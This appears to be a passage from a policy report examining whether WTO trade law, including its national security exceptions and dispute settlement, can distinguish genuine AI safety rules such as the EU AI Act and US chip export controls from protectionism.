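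The standards are badly late. According to the European Parliament, CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The missing standards were one reason lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties. The law postponing them, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. It also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and it reduces paperwork for smaller companies. The duties for AI in machinery will come through separate rules, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

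The first standard written for the Act appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for the quality management system that Article 17 requires. The other standards were still in development in October.

The Act's postponement is weak evidence of good faith. A government eager to use the Act against American and Chinese companies would have had little reason to postpone it, but European companies also wanted more time.

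### Does the Act comply with WTO law?

Soprana (2024), in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, found that the Act's bans could conflict with both agreements because they may restrict market access and may discriminate between like AI-powered goods or services. Soprana thinks WTO rules need adapting or clarifying for AI but expects this to be politically difficult.

The EU bans social scoring, in which an AI system rates people by their behaviour and the rating leads to unfair treatment. Under the reasoning in the online betting ruling, this ban could breach a market-access promise in a service sector that the EU has fully opened, even though the ban also covers European companies. The EU would then need an exception, such as the one for public morals.

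The likeness problem arises because the Act often regulates uses of a technology rather than the technology itself. It bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools but classes it as high-risk elsewhere. A foreign company that sells the software to employers could argue that its product is like a European one sold to shops. The EU could answer that employees have more to fear from refusing to be monitored than shoppers do. That reason does not depend on where the software comes from, so the ban would be fairly easy to defend if officials applied it evenly.

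Ko's study of the high-risk duties finds several possible conflicts with the TBT rules on conformity assessment. One arises when a system changes after approval. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", unless the provider planned the change and included it in the original assessment. If officials apply this rule loosely, the certificate may be weak evidence about the system people are using. If they demand a new assessment after every small update, the procedure may be stricter than "adequate confidence" requires.

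Ko also doubts that companies can meet the duty to use data that are representative, complete and free of errors, since nobody can check every item in a huge training set. China made a similar complaint to the WTO's TBT committee in 2022. However, the final Act does not demand perfection, because it requires data to be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible". A regulator that ignored this qualification would be open to challenge under the TBT Agreement.

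Another possible conflict concerns trade secrets, because a notified body may ask for access to a trained model and its parameters. Ko argues that this could breach the duty to protect confidential information, and could demand more than is needed to be confident that a system complies, because the parameters may not reveal why a model made a decision. This objection is weaker than it looks because the Act allows such access only after other reasonable ways of checking have failed, and most of the high-risk uses it lists never go to a notified body. The TBT Agreement also lets officials ask for secrets they need, as long as they protect a foreign company's secrets as well as a domestic one's.

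Ko concludes that the friction comes less from faults in the Act than from trade rules written for physical products that stay the same after testing. This argument is persuasive for systems that keep learning from their users. But many developers release a fixed version of a model and later replace it with another, and an assessor can test each version. The remaining problems are then mostly the cost and speed of testing, which the TBT Agreement already covers.

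### Common specifications

If harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, the European Commission can write its own technical rules, called common specifications. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, criticised this power in 2023, before the Act became law. ITIF's *Europe Goes Protectionist on Global Technical Standards* argues that the EU wanted to give its own companies an advantage by replacing international standards with local ones. It warns that officials could set deadlines that the standards bodies could not meet, and then write the specifications in private. It also rejects the EU's claim that it needs its own standards to protect European values, because the EU can protect those values through legislation.

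The EU presents common specifications as a fallback. Under the reasoning attached to the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the European Commission may adopt them when harmonised standards are not available. It may do so, for example, if the standards bodies refuse the work or miss a deadline, or if their standards neglect fundamental rights. If a standard is late because it is technically complex, the Commission should take that into account before adopting common specifications. The text also encourages the Commission to cooperate with international standards bodies (Springlex, 2024).

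ITIF was right that the deadlines were unrealistic. But the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it was not planning the common specifications ITIF feared, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate (European Commission reply to the Ombudsman). Lawmakers then gave companies more time. ITIF also overstated the effect of common specifications by calling them mandatory. Under the Act, a company can use another solution if it justifies that solution as at least equivalent, though this can still be expensive for a foreign company whose products were designed for a different standard.

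The EU's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 is a better test of the charge. In the same reply, the Commission said it had assessed the standard and found it unsuitable for Article 17, because the two differed fundamentally in their objectives and their understanding of risk. They do differ in this way, since ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage the effects of uncertainty on its own objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights. A company could manage risks to its own objectives well and still build an unfair hiring system.

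A complainant relying on the sardines ruling would have to show that ISO/IEC 42001 could achieve the Act's aims, which looks difficult. It might do better to ask why the EU could not keep most of the standard and add the missing duties. The EU has partly done this. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, the draft European standard included an annex mapping it to ISO/IEC 42001, which should save certified companies some work. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Leon Smith called the quality management standard "home-grown" but noted that another draft in the programme came from ISO and IEC. Using both kinds of standard fits the EU's explanation better than it fits a plan to shut out international standards, though the explanation would need checking for each standard the EU rejects.

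### Who writes the standards

The presumption makes a standard valuable to whoever writes it. If a few companies can get their existing procedures into the text, they will comply at little cost while their rivals have to rebuild their products. Exporters can also push for a lax standard, which their governments can then use to challenge stricter rules abroad. Codex adopted its hormone standards in 1995, during the transatlantic dispute over hormones. The vote was 33 to 29 with seven abstentions, which is poor evidence of scientific agreement.

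Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that large technology companies dominated the committee writing the AI Act's standards. The Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in a survey of the committee. It added that industry has the necessary expertise and will be the standards' main user, and that an organisation representing small businesses leads the group working on risk and quality management.

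The survey doesn't settle how much influence companies have. An "independent" expert may be a consultant with undisclosed clients, and a company that pays someone to attend every meeting can have more influence than a charity that sends a volunteer to a few. Outsiders cannot easily check whom the experts work for, because the committee does not publish their affiliations. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (November 2026) found no maladministration but suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness.

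ITIF expected European standards to disadvantage foreign companies, whereas the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory fears that the largest technology companies, many of them American, have too much influence over those standards. If the campaign group is right, the standards will probably hurt consumers and small companies, including European ones, and WTO rules on discrimination would do little to protect them.

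### Agreeing on tests before limits

Governments may be able to agree on how to test AI models long before they agree on how much risk to accept, a choice WTO law leaves to each of them. Common tests would make it much easier to see whether a government applies its chosen level of protection fairly.

Suppose three countries use the same test of how often a model can break into a simulated company network. The first bans models that succeed more than 10% of the time, the second requires extra safeguards above 30%, and the third has no limit. A foreign model that scores 20% would be illegal only in the first country, but that difference alone is not a sign of protectionism. If the first country also allows a domestic model that scores 40%, it is applying its own limit inconsistently, and its government cannot attribute this to different testing methods.

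This approach works best for harms that evaluators can define without first settling a moral question, so it is harder to apply to bias. Evaluators might test whether a hiring system selects men and women at the same rate, or whether it judges qualified men and qualified women equally accurately. A system can pass one test and fail the other, so choosing a test involves deciding what counts as fair. Ko similarly argues that cultural and political differences make it hard to agree on international standards for bias and privacy.

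An agreed test can also quickly become less useful. Developers may train their models to pass it, and a set of hacking tasks that separates stronger models from weaker ones this year may be too easy the next. International standards often take several years to write and revise. Standardising what evaluators report about their tests may therefore be more practical, including the version of the model, the state of its safeguards and the resources it had. Those details would remain useful even if the tasks changed, and a foreign regulator needs them to decide whether it can accept a result without repeating the test.

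## When the restriction is called national security

A government whose AI restriction would fail the tests of evidence, consistency or necessity may still be able to defend it on national security grounds. GATT Article XXI and GATS Article XIV *bis* excuse measures that protect a member's "essential security interests". Neither article requires the government to assess the risk, treat similar risks alike or use a milder measure if one is available, and neither has a chapeau to rule out disguised restrictions. A government therefore has good reason to describe a safety restriction as a security measure, whether it is protecting its people or its companies.

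### What the exceptions cover

GATT Article XXI allows a government to take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security in three situations: when the action concerns nuclear materials, when it concerns trade in arms or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, and when it is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". A government may also withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security. GATS Article XIV *bis* is nearly identical but refers to services that supply a military.

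These situations fit export controls better than import bans. A chip sold abroad may end up with a foreign army, but a foreign chatbot that local students use for homework does not supply a military establishment. To justify banning the chatbot, a government would normally have to point to a war or an emergency.

The TBT Agreement lists national security among the legitimate aims of a product rule, so a government that sets security requirements for the AI in cars must still avoid restricting trade more than necessary. Tribunals have not settled whether GATT Article XXI could excuse a breach of the TBT Agreement.

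### Who judges a threat

The United States reads the words "which it considers" as applying to everything that follows them. On this reading, each government decides for itself what its security interests are, whether an emergency exists and what it must do, and a panel can only record that the government has invoked the exception. The argument for this reading is that governments are responsible for their citizens' survival, while trade judges lack both the intelligence reports and any legal standard for measuring a threat. The main objection, which Ukraine raised in a dispute with Russia, is that this would let a government that had broken a WTO rule decide the outcome of its own case.

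That dispute, *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, produced the first WTO ruling on Article XXI in 2019. After seizing Crimea, Russia had restricted road and rail transport of Ukrainian goods across its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel held that a government may judge what is necessary, but that the panel can check whether a war or emergency exists. Political and economic quarrels do not count unless they give rise to defence, military or public order interests. The government must also state its security interests in good faith, and in more detail the further the situation is from armed conflict. Its measures must at least plausibly protect those interests. Russia met these conditions and won.

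| Dispute and year of report | Claimed emergency | Did the panel accept it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian limits on Ukrainian transit (2019) | Conflict with Ukraine | Yes | Russia won |
| Saudi treatment of a Qatari broadcaster (2020) | Severed relations with Qatar | Yes | The exception covered obstacles to Qataris enforcing their rights, but not a refusal to prosecute piracy |
| American steel and aluminium tariffs (2022) | Excess production worldwide | No | The United States lost |
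| American labelling of Hong Kong goods as Chinese (2022) | Loss of freedoms in Hong Kong | No | The United States lost |

The panel ruled against Saudi Arabia on piracy because it saw no connection between the country's stated aim of ending all dealings with Qataris and its tolerance of a Saudi channel that broadcast stolen programmes.

In the steel dispute, the United States argued that imports were closing its mills and would leave it short of capacity in a national emergency. The panel replied that an emergency in international relations must affect those relations about as gravely as war, and that the condition of a domestic industry was irrelevant. The Hong Kong panel required "a breakdown or near breakdown" in relations. It noted that the United States had changed only particular aspects of its dealings with Hong Kong, which suggested that relations had not collapsed.

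The United States appealed these reports to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases, so the reports have no legal force. Its ambassador to the WTO, María Pagán, objected that a member "cannot be expected to wait until it is too late to act". Her objection is serious for AI, because a government that fears a dangerous model will want to act before anyone uses it in an attack.

### When a government may act, and how

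Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis (2024) argue in *The National Security Exception at the WTO* that the panels have concentrated on when a government may act and have hardly examined how. Both American defences failed because the panels found no emergency, so neither panel examined exactly what the United States was trying to protect or whether its measures would help. Whether the timing was justified can also depend on secret information, since the public may learn of another country's weapons programme years after the governments involved.

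"National security" covers aims that call for different policies. Suppose a country worries about its supply of semiconductors. If it wants its own factories to produce a certain amount, a subsidy works best, because consumers can still buy imports at the world price. If it wants to depend less on imports, a tariff works better, because it both raises domestic production and reduces consumption. In a simple example from Pinchis-Paulsen and her co-authors, these two effects are equal, so a subsidy must be twice as large as a tariff to cut imports by the same amount.

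One proposal is for a panel to ask the government to state its aim precisely, then check for a rational connection between that aim and the measure. A stricter panel could ask whether the measure contributes significantly to the aim. In the steel case, the Trump administration wanted American producers to use more than 80% of their capacity. If the real need was a minimum level of production, tariffs were a worse tool than a subsidy, and the United States would have had to explain why it chose them.

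This kind of review would still be much easier to pass than the necessity test, because it would not consider milder alternatives. It would mostly catch crude cases, like the Saudi one. But for AI it has an advantage over the panels' approach. Panels can reject a well-designed precaution because no crisis has begun, and once one has, they let a government take nearly any plausible measure.

### China's complaint about chip controls

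AI chips are processors that carry out the enormous number of calculations needed to train and run models. In October 2022 the United States tightened its licensing rules for sending advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, with officials expected to refuse licences by default. China complained to the WTO that December and has since expanded its complaint three times. The United States answered that national security is a political matter that the WTO cannot review. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) examines how the case might go before a WTO panel, which it had not yet reached.

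China's two main claims are that the United States gives other destinations easier terms, contrary to GATT Article I, and that the licences restrict exports, contrary to Article XI. Jaffe considers even these claims uncertain, because no tribunal has ruled on such claims against a security-based export control. The nearest precedent dates from 1949, when Czechoslovakia challenged American export licences that discriminated against Eastern Europe. Czechoslovakia warned that if the security exception covered anything that added to a country's "war potential", it would cover practically everything. GATT members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1 without examining whether the licences were discriminatory.

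China would probably establish a breach of Article XI, which expressly covers restrictions imposed through "export licences". A 1999 panel on Indian import licensing held that a licence is a restriction if officials have discretion to refuse it. The United States could argue that the article forbids only licences that share out a quota, but that argument looks weak given that text and ruling. If China did establish a breach, the outcome would depend on the security exception.

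Jaffe expects the United States to struggle to prove an emergency, given how it lost the steel and Hong Kong disputes. It would do better to invoke the clause on goods that supply a military establishment, which no tribunal has interpreted. The legal scholar Kentaro Ikeda proposes a test that would consider how likely the product is to reach a military, how sensitive and widely used it is, and whether there is military tension. Reuters reported in 2024 that China's military had obtained chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer, despite the controls, which supports the American case. Jaffe calls the overall dispute a close call.

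Ikeda's test would usefully limit the exception. Armies also buy trucks, phones and office software, so without a limit like it the clause could cover almost any export, as Czechoslovakia feared.

### Security and a commercial lead

The security case for the controls is that training the most capable models takes many advanced chips, which officials can count and stop at a border much more easily than model weights. With fewer chips, China's armed forces and state hackers could train and run fewer models for planning attacks or designing weapons. China replies that the controls cover civilian products and commercial companies, and are meant to preserve America's technological "leadership".

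Like other export restrictions, limits on chip exports reduce the sales of domestic companies, in this case American chipmakers. Any protectionism would instead benefit American AI developers, whose Chinese rivals are left with less computing power.

American officials have openly cited both aims. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on some chip sales to China, including sales of Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) bases the change on objectives that include the need to "maintain the United States' technological superiority". The licence conditions reflect several aims.

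| Condition for selling the chips to China | What it seems to protect |
|---|---|
| The buyer must screen customers and keep prohibited users from gaining remote access | Security |
| An independent American laboratory must check the chips' performance | Security, by catching chips stronger than the licence allows |
| The sales must not delay American customers' orders or take factory capacity from them | American users' supply |
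| Shipments to China may be at most half of those to American customers | America's lead in computing power |

Keeping a lead over a rival can also be a security aim, because military advantage is relative. This could justify the limit on China's share. The priority for American orders is harder to explain on security grounds alone, since it applies to an advertising company's orders as well as the air force's.

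Under the January rule, a Chinese company could receive a case-by-case review for chips going to a data centre in Shanghai, but still faced a presumption of refusal if the data centre was in Malaysia. The opposite rule would seem better for security, because American officials can probably inspect a Malaysian site more easily. The government might answer that direct shipments to China are easier to count and test. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates the licence requirement for foreign offices of Chinese companies to November 2023, before the January rule.

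### The rule on remote access

Chinese companies could avoid the controls by renting time on chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance. The January rule covered chips rated below 21,000 units, so about 570 chips near that limit would reach the threshold. Data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence.

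Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models, and links it to growing fears about hacking and bioweapon design. The official announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), mentions national security alongside "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes". John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would strengthen national security laws and "help protect America's lead in the AI race".

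These statements show mixed motives, but not whether the United States would have adopted the rule for security alone. The rule's design is more informative. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials see a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying users with American headquarters are exempt, as long as the seller reports the transactions. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore expand without a licence that its Malaysian or Japanese competitor needs. The exemption may have a security reason, since American prosecutors can more easily prosecute an American parent company. But the government could have offered the same terms to foreign companies that accepted equally strict reporting and inspection.

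Another reason for doubt is that the United States has bargained with its controls. In September 2025 it extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. It then suspended the extension for a year in exchange for China easing its own controls on critical minerals. A government that believed the extension was essential to its security should have been reluctant to trade it away. But some of those minerals have military uses, so the United States may have exchanged one security interest for another.

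If China challenged the remote-access rule, the exception for military supply would be harder to apply than it is for direct chip sales. The chips would stay in a commercial data centre in another country, and a Chinese military user would receive only computing power. The United States would have to argue that this supplies a military "indirectly", and explain why the rule covers Chinese companies that work only for civilians. Its best answer would be that Chinese authorities could demand access to those companies' models later.

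### Can AI safety and national security be separated?

Safety and security overlap most where someone could use a model as a weapon. A model that can break into a hospital's network or help design a pathogen is dangerous whether a criminal or a foreign army uses it, and evaluators measure those abilities the same way in both cases. Government AI institutes have changed to reflect this overlap. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how the UK renamed its institute to refer to security and the United States reoriented its own around national security.

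The two concerns should still lead to different restrictions. If the danger is what a model can do for any user, a government should be equally strict with equally capable models from every country. If the danger is who controls the model or the chips, it makes sense to treat a hostile state's companies differently from an ally's, even when the technology is identical.

This is a problem for any definition of protectionism based on what a government would do if the firms were its own. A genuine security measure against a hostile state's companies can fail that test, because foreign control is the danger. Comparing foreign companies with one another is more useful. A government worried about hostile control should restrict companies from other states that pose a similar threat, and it should be able to explain why an ally's company is riskier than one of its own. The exemption for American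 companies in Malaysia needs that kind of explanation.

Calling misuse a security problem would not help a government much under the panels' reading. A criminal gang's cyberattack or a lone terrorist's pathogen could kill many people without causing an emergency in international relations. A government that fears such harm would do better to rely on the general exceptions for protecting life or health, and to prove that its restriction is necessary. The security label helps a government most if each government may judge for itself whether the security exception applies, or if no tribunal can issue a binding ruling.

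### What a government could disclose

Governments often say they cannot prove a security threat without revealing secrets. Article XXI partly supports them, and Pinchis-Paulsen and colleagues doubt that a panel could count a government's silence against it when the treaty permits that silence. But Russia won its case without disclosing much, because the panel accepted that Russia's conflict with Ukraine was publicly known.

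Much of the evidence about AI capability need not be secret. Anyone can test a model that is on public sale, and the British and American institutes published their cyber tests of Kimi K3 a week after its release. A government could publish the kind of task, the model's success rate, the state of its safeguards and the results for domestic models, while leaving out the working attacks. Biological tests need more caution, because even the questions may give a reader clues about how to make a weapon. The government could still say who ran the tests, what beginners achieved with and without the model, and what result would lead it to lift the restriction.

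Evidence about a foreign government's intentions is harder to share because it may come from spies, but some is public. RUSI recounts a case disclosed by Anthropic in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. The case is good evidence that state hackers use AI, but weaker evidence for chip controls, since the group did not need to train its own model.

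A government can also publish its rules while keeping its intelligence secret. RUSI contrasts the EU AI Act, which sets out in law when officials may demand access to a model, with an American executive order of June 2026. The order asks developers to give the government an early look at models above a classified threshold. Secrecy may stop developers from designing models to fall just below the threshold, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials apply the same threshold to every company.

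The published rules on model weights have also shrunk. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration never enforced the framework, and the November 2026 rule repealed the control. The government can still restrict a particular model by private letter, as it did with Fable 5.

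## Who could apply the tests to AI

The tests of evidence, consistency and necessity depend on a body that can obtain evidence companies and governments may prefer to hide, rule while the decision still matters, and make a losing government comply. WTO panels have long experience of applying such tests to food and manufactured goods, but their record is mixed, and AI would be harder for them.

### What governments did after losing

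The EU never lifted its ban on hormone-treated beef. In 1999, the year after it lost its appeal, the United States and Canada got permission to retaliate. According to The Cattle Site's *WTO Dispute on Hormone-treated Meat* (2008), they could charge 100% duties on European exports worth US$116.8 million and C$11.3 million a year. Part of the cost fell on producers, such as Roquefort makers, who had no stake in how farmers raised cattle. In 2009 the EU agreed to admit more American beef from untreated cattle, and the United States later dropped its duties. The EU's willingness to bear the duties for so long shows how much it wanted the ban, but not whether it wanted it for safety or for protection.

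After the WTO Appellate Body ruled against its salmon ban, Australia carried out a new risk analysis and, in July 1999, replaced the ban with quarantine conditions. Canada challenged these too. In 2000 a panel accepted ten of the eleven new measures but rejected a rule that salmon could leave quarantine only in "consumer-ready" form. It also ruled against a separate ban in Tasmania, where Australia's salmon farms had developed. Taylor (2000), in *The WTO Panel Decision on Australia's Salmon Import Guidelines*, took the result as evidence that the SPS Agreement leaves governments room to protect health. This seems right, since Australia kept most of its precautions once it had done the research. But the dispute took more than four and a half years, from Canada's first request for talks to the settlement.

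Most losing governments seem to comply in the end. Reich (2017), in *The effectiveness of the WTO dispute settlement system*, counted 141 disputes between 1995 and 2015 in which a tribunal found a violation. Complainants requested permission to retaliate in 27 of them. If a request signals non-compliance, governments complied about 80% of the time. However, when complainants asked panels to check compliance, the panels found full compliance in only three of 36 reports. The United States was the target of 26 of the 38 requests to retaliate, the EU of six and China of none. Antigua, which won the online betting case, made one of the requests against the United States.

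Reich's figures cover every kind of dispute, and compliance may be worse than average for safety rules. Spilker's *Compliance with WTO Dispute Rulings* (2012) examines how long governments took to comply in 96 cases. For manufactured goods, a government that had used a complex trade barrier was about 90% less likely to comply at any given time than one that had used a tariff or quota. Her complex barriers include technical regulations, but also subsidies and anti-dumping duties, so the result is only a rough guide to safety rules. In one extreme case concerning health and the environment, a panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals of genetically modified crops. EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026) shows European diplomats still reporting on the progress of these approvals twenty years later.

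The WTO's remedies would work poorly for AI. Retaliation must match the trade the complainant lost, so a country whose developer gives away its model weights might win the right to almost no retaliation. The WTO also awards nothing for past losses, which, as Reich points out, rewards governments for delay. A short restriction can end before any remedy is available. The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, less than a third of the time normally allowed for consultations.

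### Finding experts whom both sides accept

WTO panellists are mostly trade officials, diplomats and lawyers, so they need help with science. They should consult experts under the SPS Agreement, choosing them after hearing from both sides, and may set up a technical expert group under the TBT Agreement. In practice, panels usually consult several scientists individually. They ask organisations such as Codex for names, let the two governments comment on the candidates and send written questions to the people they select. The experts reply in writing and then attend a meeting where both sides can question them.

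Either government can object to a candidate, and a panel that dismisses a good objection may have its ruling overturned. In the 2008 hormones case, according to The Cattle Site's report of the EU's account, the Appellate Body faulted the panel for relying on experts who lacked the required impartiality. Two of them had taken part in an international committee's assessments of the same hormones. The EU's new law rejected that committee's conclusions, so the panel was asking these scientists to judge criticism of work they had contributed to.

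This would happen often with AI. Many leading researchers work for developers, own shares in them or depend on them for access to models. Staff at UK AISI and CAISI know Kimi K3's hacking abilities well because they tested them, but if a restriction were based on those tests, China could object to the testers serving as advisers in the case. AI has no equivalent of Codex to suggest other names. A panel could turn to academics who study open-weight models, but some will never have had full access to the most capable closed ones.

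Researchers are so divided over catastrophic risk that the choice of experts could decide a case. A government that lost this way would have an excuse to ignore the ruling. Prévost makes a similar point about food and health, warning that panels that intrude too far on regulatory choices can make governments less willing to comply.

Secrecy is also an obstacle. Panels can limit who sees confidential business information, but they deal with governments and cannot order a developer to hand over its weights or test results. They may draw conclusions from a government's refusal to provide evidence, but this helps little if the evidence belongs to a company in a third country or the government withholds it under a security exception. An expert acceptable to China is also unlikely to get clearance to read American intelligence reports.

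An independent laboratory can more easily check a government's tests of an open-weight model, because it can run them again on the same file. With a hosted model, the provider may have changed or withdrawn the version that officials tested.

Cases are slow compared with AI development. Taylor gives the intended length as one year, or 15 months with an appeal, but many take longer. A ruling on how well a particular model can attack a computer network would probably be out of date before it appeared. But a ruling on a government's method could remain useful after the models involved were obsolete. For example, a panel might decide whether officials may ban a company's new model because of tests on its old one.

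### Appeals into the void

A panel's ruling may also never take effect if the loser appeals. Three judges must hear each appeal, but the Appellate Body has had no judges since 2020. WTO members appoint them by consensus, so a single government can block appointments. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members to start filling the vacancies. The United States refused, and the proposal failed for the 102nd time. American officials say the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that governments had never agreed to, and they have listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

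WTO members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, and because the WTO's appeals court has no judges, an appeal stays pending indefinitely. Trade lawyers call this "appealing into the void". In a recent example described by Naidu (2026) in *Into the Void*, a panel ruled on 30 January 2026 that American tax credits favouring domestic content broke several WTO agreements, and the United States appealed. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) points out that the United States was blocking appointments to that court at the time.

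Some members have agreed on a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Appeals in disputes between participants go to arbitrators chosen at random from a pool of ten, and their decision is binding. When Cambodia joined in September 2026, the arrangement covered 62 WTO members and 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). China, the EU, Britain and Japan signed the MPIA members' *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026), but the United States did not. Whether a complaint about AI could produce a binding ruling therefore depends largely on who brings it and against whom.

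| Possible complaint | Could the loser appeal into the void? |
|---|---|
| China against the EU's cybersecurity rules | No, because both have joined the interim arrangement |
| China against American chip controls | Yes |
| The United States against the EU AI Act | Yes |
| The United States against China's filing regime for AI services | Yes |

Two governments can also arrange their own arbitration. In June 2026, the EU and Indonesia agreed that either could take an appeal to arbitration if they disagreed about compliance in one of their disputes, according to the EEAS.

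Governments still bring WTO cases. They started 13 in 2025, up from 10 the year before, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). *Litigating Rivalry* (Comerma, 2026) studies 327 disputes against the United States, the EU, China and Russia, and argues that the largest powers now use litigation partly as bargaining leverage. A panel report can provide leverage without becoming final. China and Türkiye received one on electric vehicles in July 2026, and in November they again asked the WTO to postpone adopting it while they looked for a solution.

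The tests are also still in use. IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* describes a panel that started from the Appellate Body's approach to reviewing scientific evidence, even though there was no longer an Appellate Body to correct it.

The WTO's dispute system seems unlikely to be repaired soon. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain out of action for years. In September 2026, Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) found no reported progress on dispute settlement since December 2024. Members did meet in October to discuss making panel reports final. That would stop governments from blocking rulings by appealing to a body that can't hear them, but it would also leave panels' mistakes uncorrected. Korea, for instance, would have lost the dispute over Japanese food, which it won on appeal.

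A restored court might still have little role in judging AI restrictions. The United States is also pushing other members to accept its reading of the security exception. Naidu warns that accepting it would create a "zone of immunity" for industrial policy.

### Questions in committee

A government can make another explain an AI rule without starting a case, by raising a "specific trade concern" in the TBT Committee. Most of these concerns involve draft rules, but the committee cannot order a government to change them.

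*Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?* (Lachmann, 2025) reports more than 61,000 notifications and 886 concerns by late 2025. Lachmann classified 47 concerns raised by mid-2025 as digital because they involved software or other intangible features, which is close to da Fonseca Azevedo's earlier count. Members had raised more than half of the 47 since 2020. Nineteen were directed at China, 16 at the EU and only three at the United States.

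China's questions about the EU AI Act show how little this can achieve. China first raised eight points, including a complaint that the draft defined AI too broadly. The EU replied that its definition overlapped with one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. China later stopped asking for a change, and the definition in the final law was still broad. Lachmann concludes that the EU clarified its rules for others but accepted little of their input.

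Other exchanges went on for years. Members raised concerns about China's cybersecurity law 26 times and its encryption law 27 times between 2017 and November 2025, and Lachmann found no sign that China was willing to change either law. China did abandon another cybersecurity measure that members had questioned, though the questions may not have been the reason.

Members have not recorded any of the digital concerns as resolved. This is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because they have recorded only 25 of all the TBT Committee's concerns as even partly resolved. None of the digital concerns has become a formal dispute, which supporters of the committee could call a success. Lachmann suggests another explanation, which is that a complainant may not want a ruling against a policy it might adopt itself, and it has less to gain from suing while the Appellate Body is empty.

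The committee's minutes may be its most useful product. If a government gives one reason for a restriction in committee and a different one before a panel, the complainant can ask what changed, much as Canada did when Australia reversed its recommendation on salmon. All 11 disputes that have produced findings under the TBT Agreement were also raised as specific trade concerns.

But this record has gaps. Hosted AI models are services, and members have raised only six digital concerns in the WTO's services council. Smaller developing countries have hardly taken part in the digital discussions. They may also be the easiest to deter, since a country with few trade lawyers might drop a sound AI rule to avoid an argument with a large exporter.

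### Trade agreements among smaller groups

Governments could write the tests into digital trade agreements, as Sekine would prefer. The existing AI clauses are a poor start. Li and Tanita (2024), in *AI-Related Disciplines*, found them in five agreements, including Singapore's agreements with Australia and Britain. Each clause is 150 to 350 words long, and none defines AI. The clauses mainly encourage the parties to consider international principles, promote ethical frameworks and share information.

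Li and Tanita also suggest that such agreements could help countries recognise each other's AI standards. A stronger clause might require a government to accept a partner's safety evaluation unless it could explain what the evaluation missed. A small arbitration panel could review that explanation without having to decide how much risk the government should accept.

States might refuse because they do not want to commit while the technology is changing so fast. The governments most likely to agree already trust each other, whereas the most bitter disputes over AI are between the United States and China. Bringing a smaller agreement into the WTO is also difficult. In July 2026 the United States and Brazil joined India and Pakistan in questioning the WTO status of such an agreement on electronic commerce, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of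 e-commerce deal* (2026).

### National regulators and courts

A country can also require its own officials to apply the tests. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) discusses two American proposals for testing models. A bill, the Great American AI Act, would have CAISI run a network of vetted auditors. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, prefers an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. The article proposes that the chosen body test every sufficiently capable model for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and let foreign models onto the market on the same terms as domestic ones.

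A statute could add the duties that trade law imposes on food regulators. Officials would have to publish a risk assessment, explain why a milder measure would not be enough and let the restriction expire unless they renewed it with new evidence. But a national regulator is part of the government whose motives are in question. An industry body may be a worse choice, since it would be open to Aidan Gomez's complaint about dominant companies writing everyone's standards.

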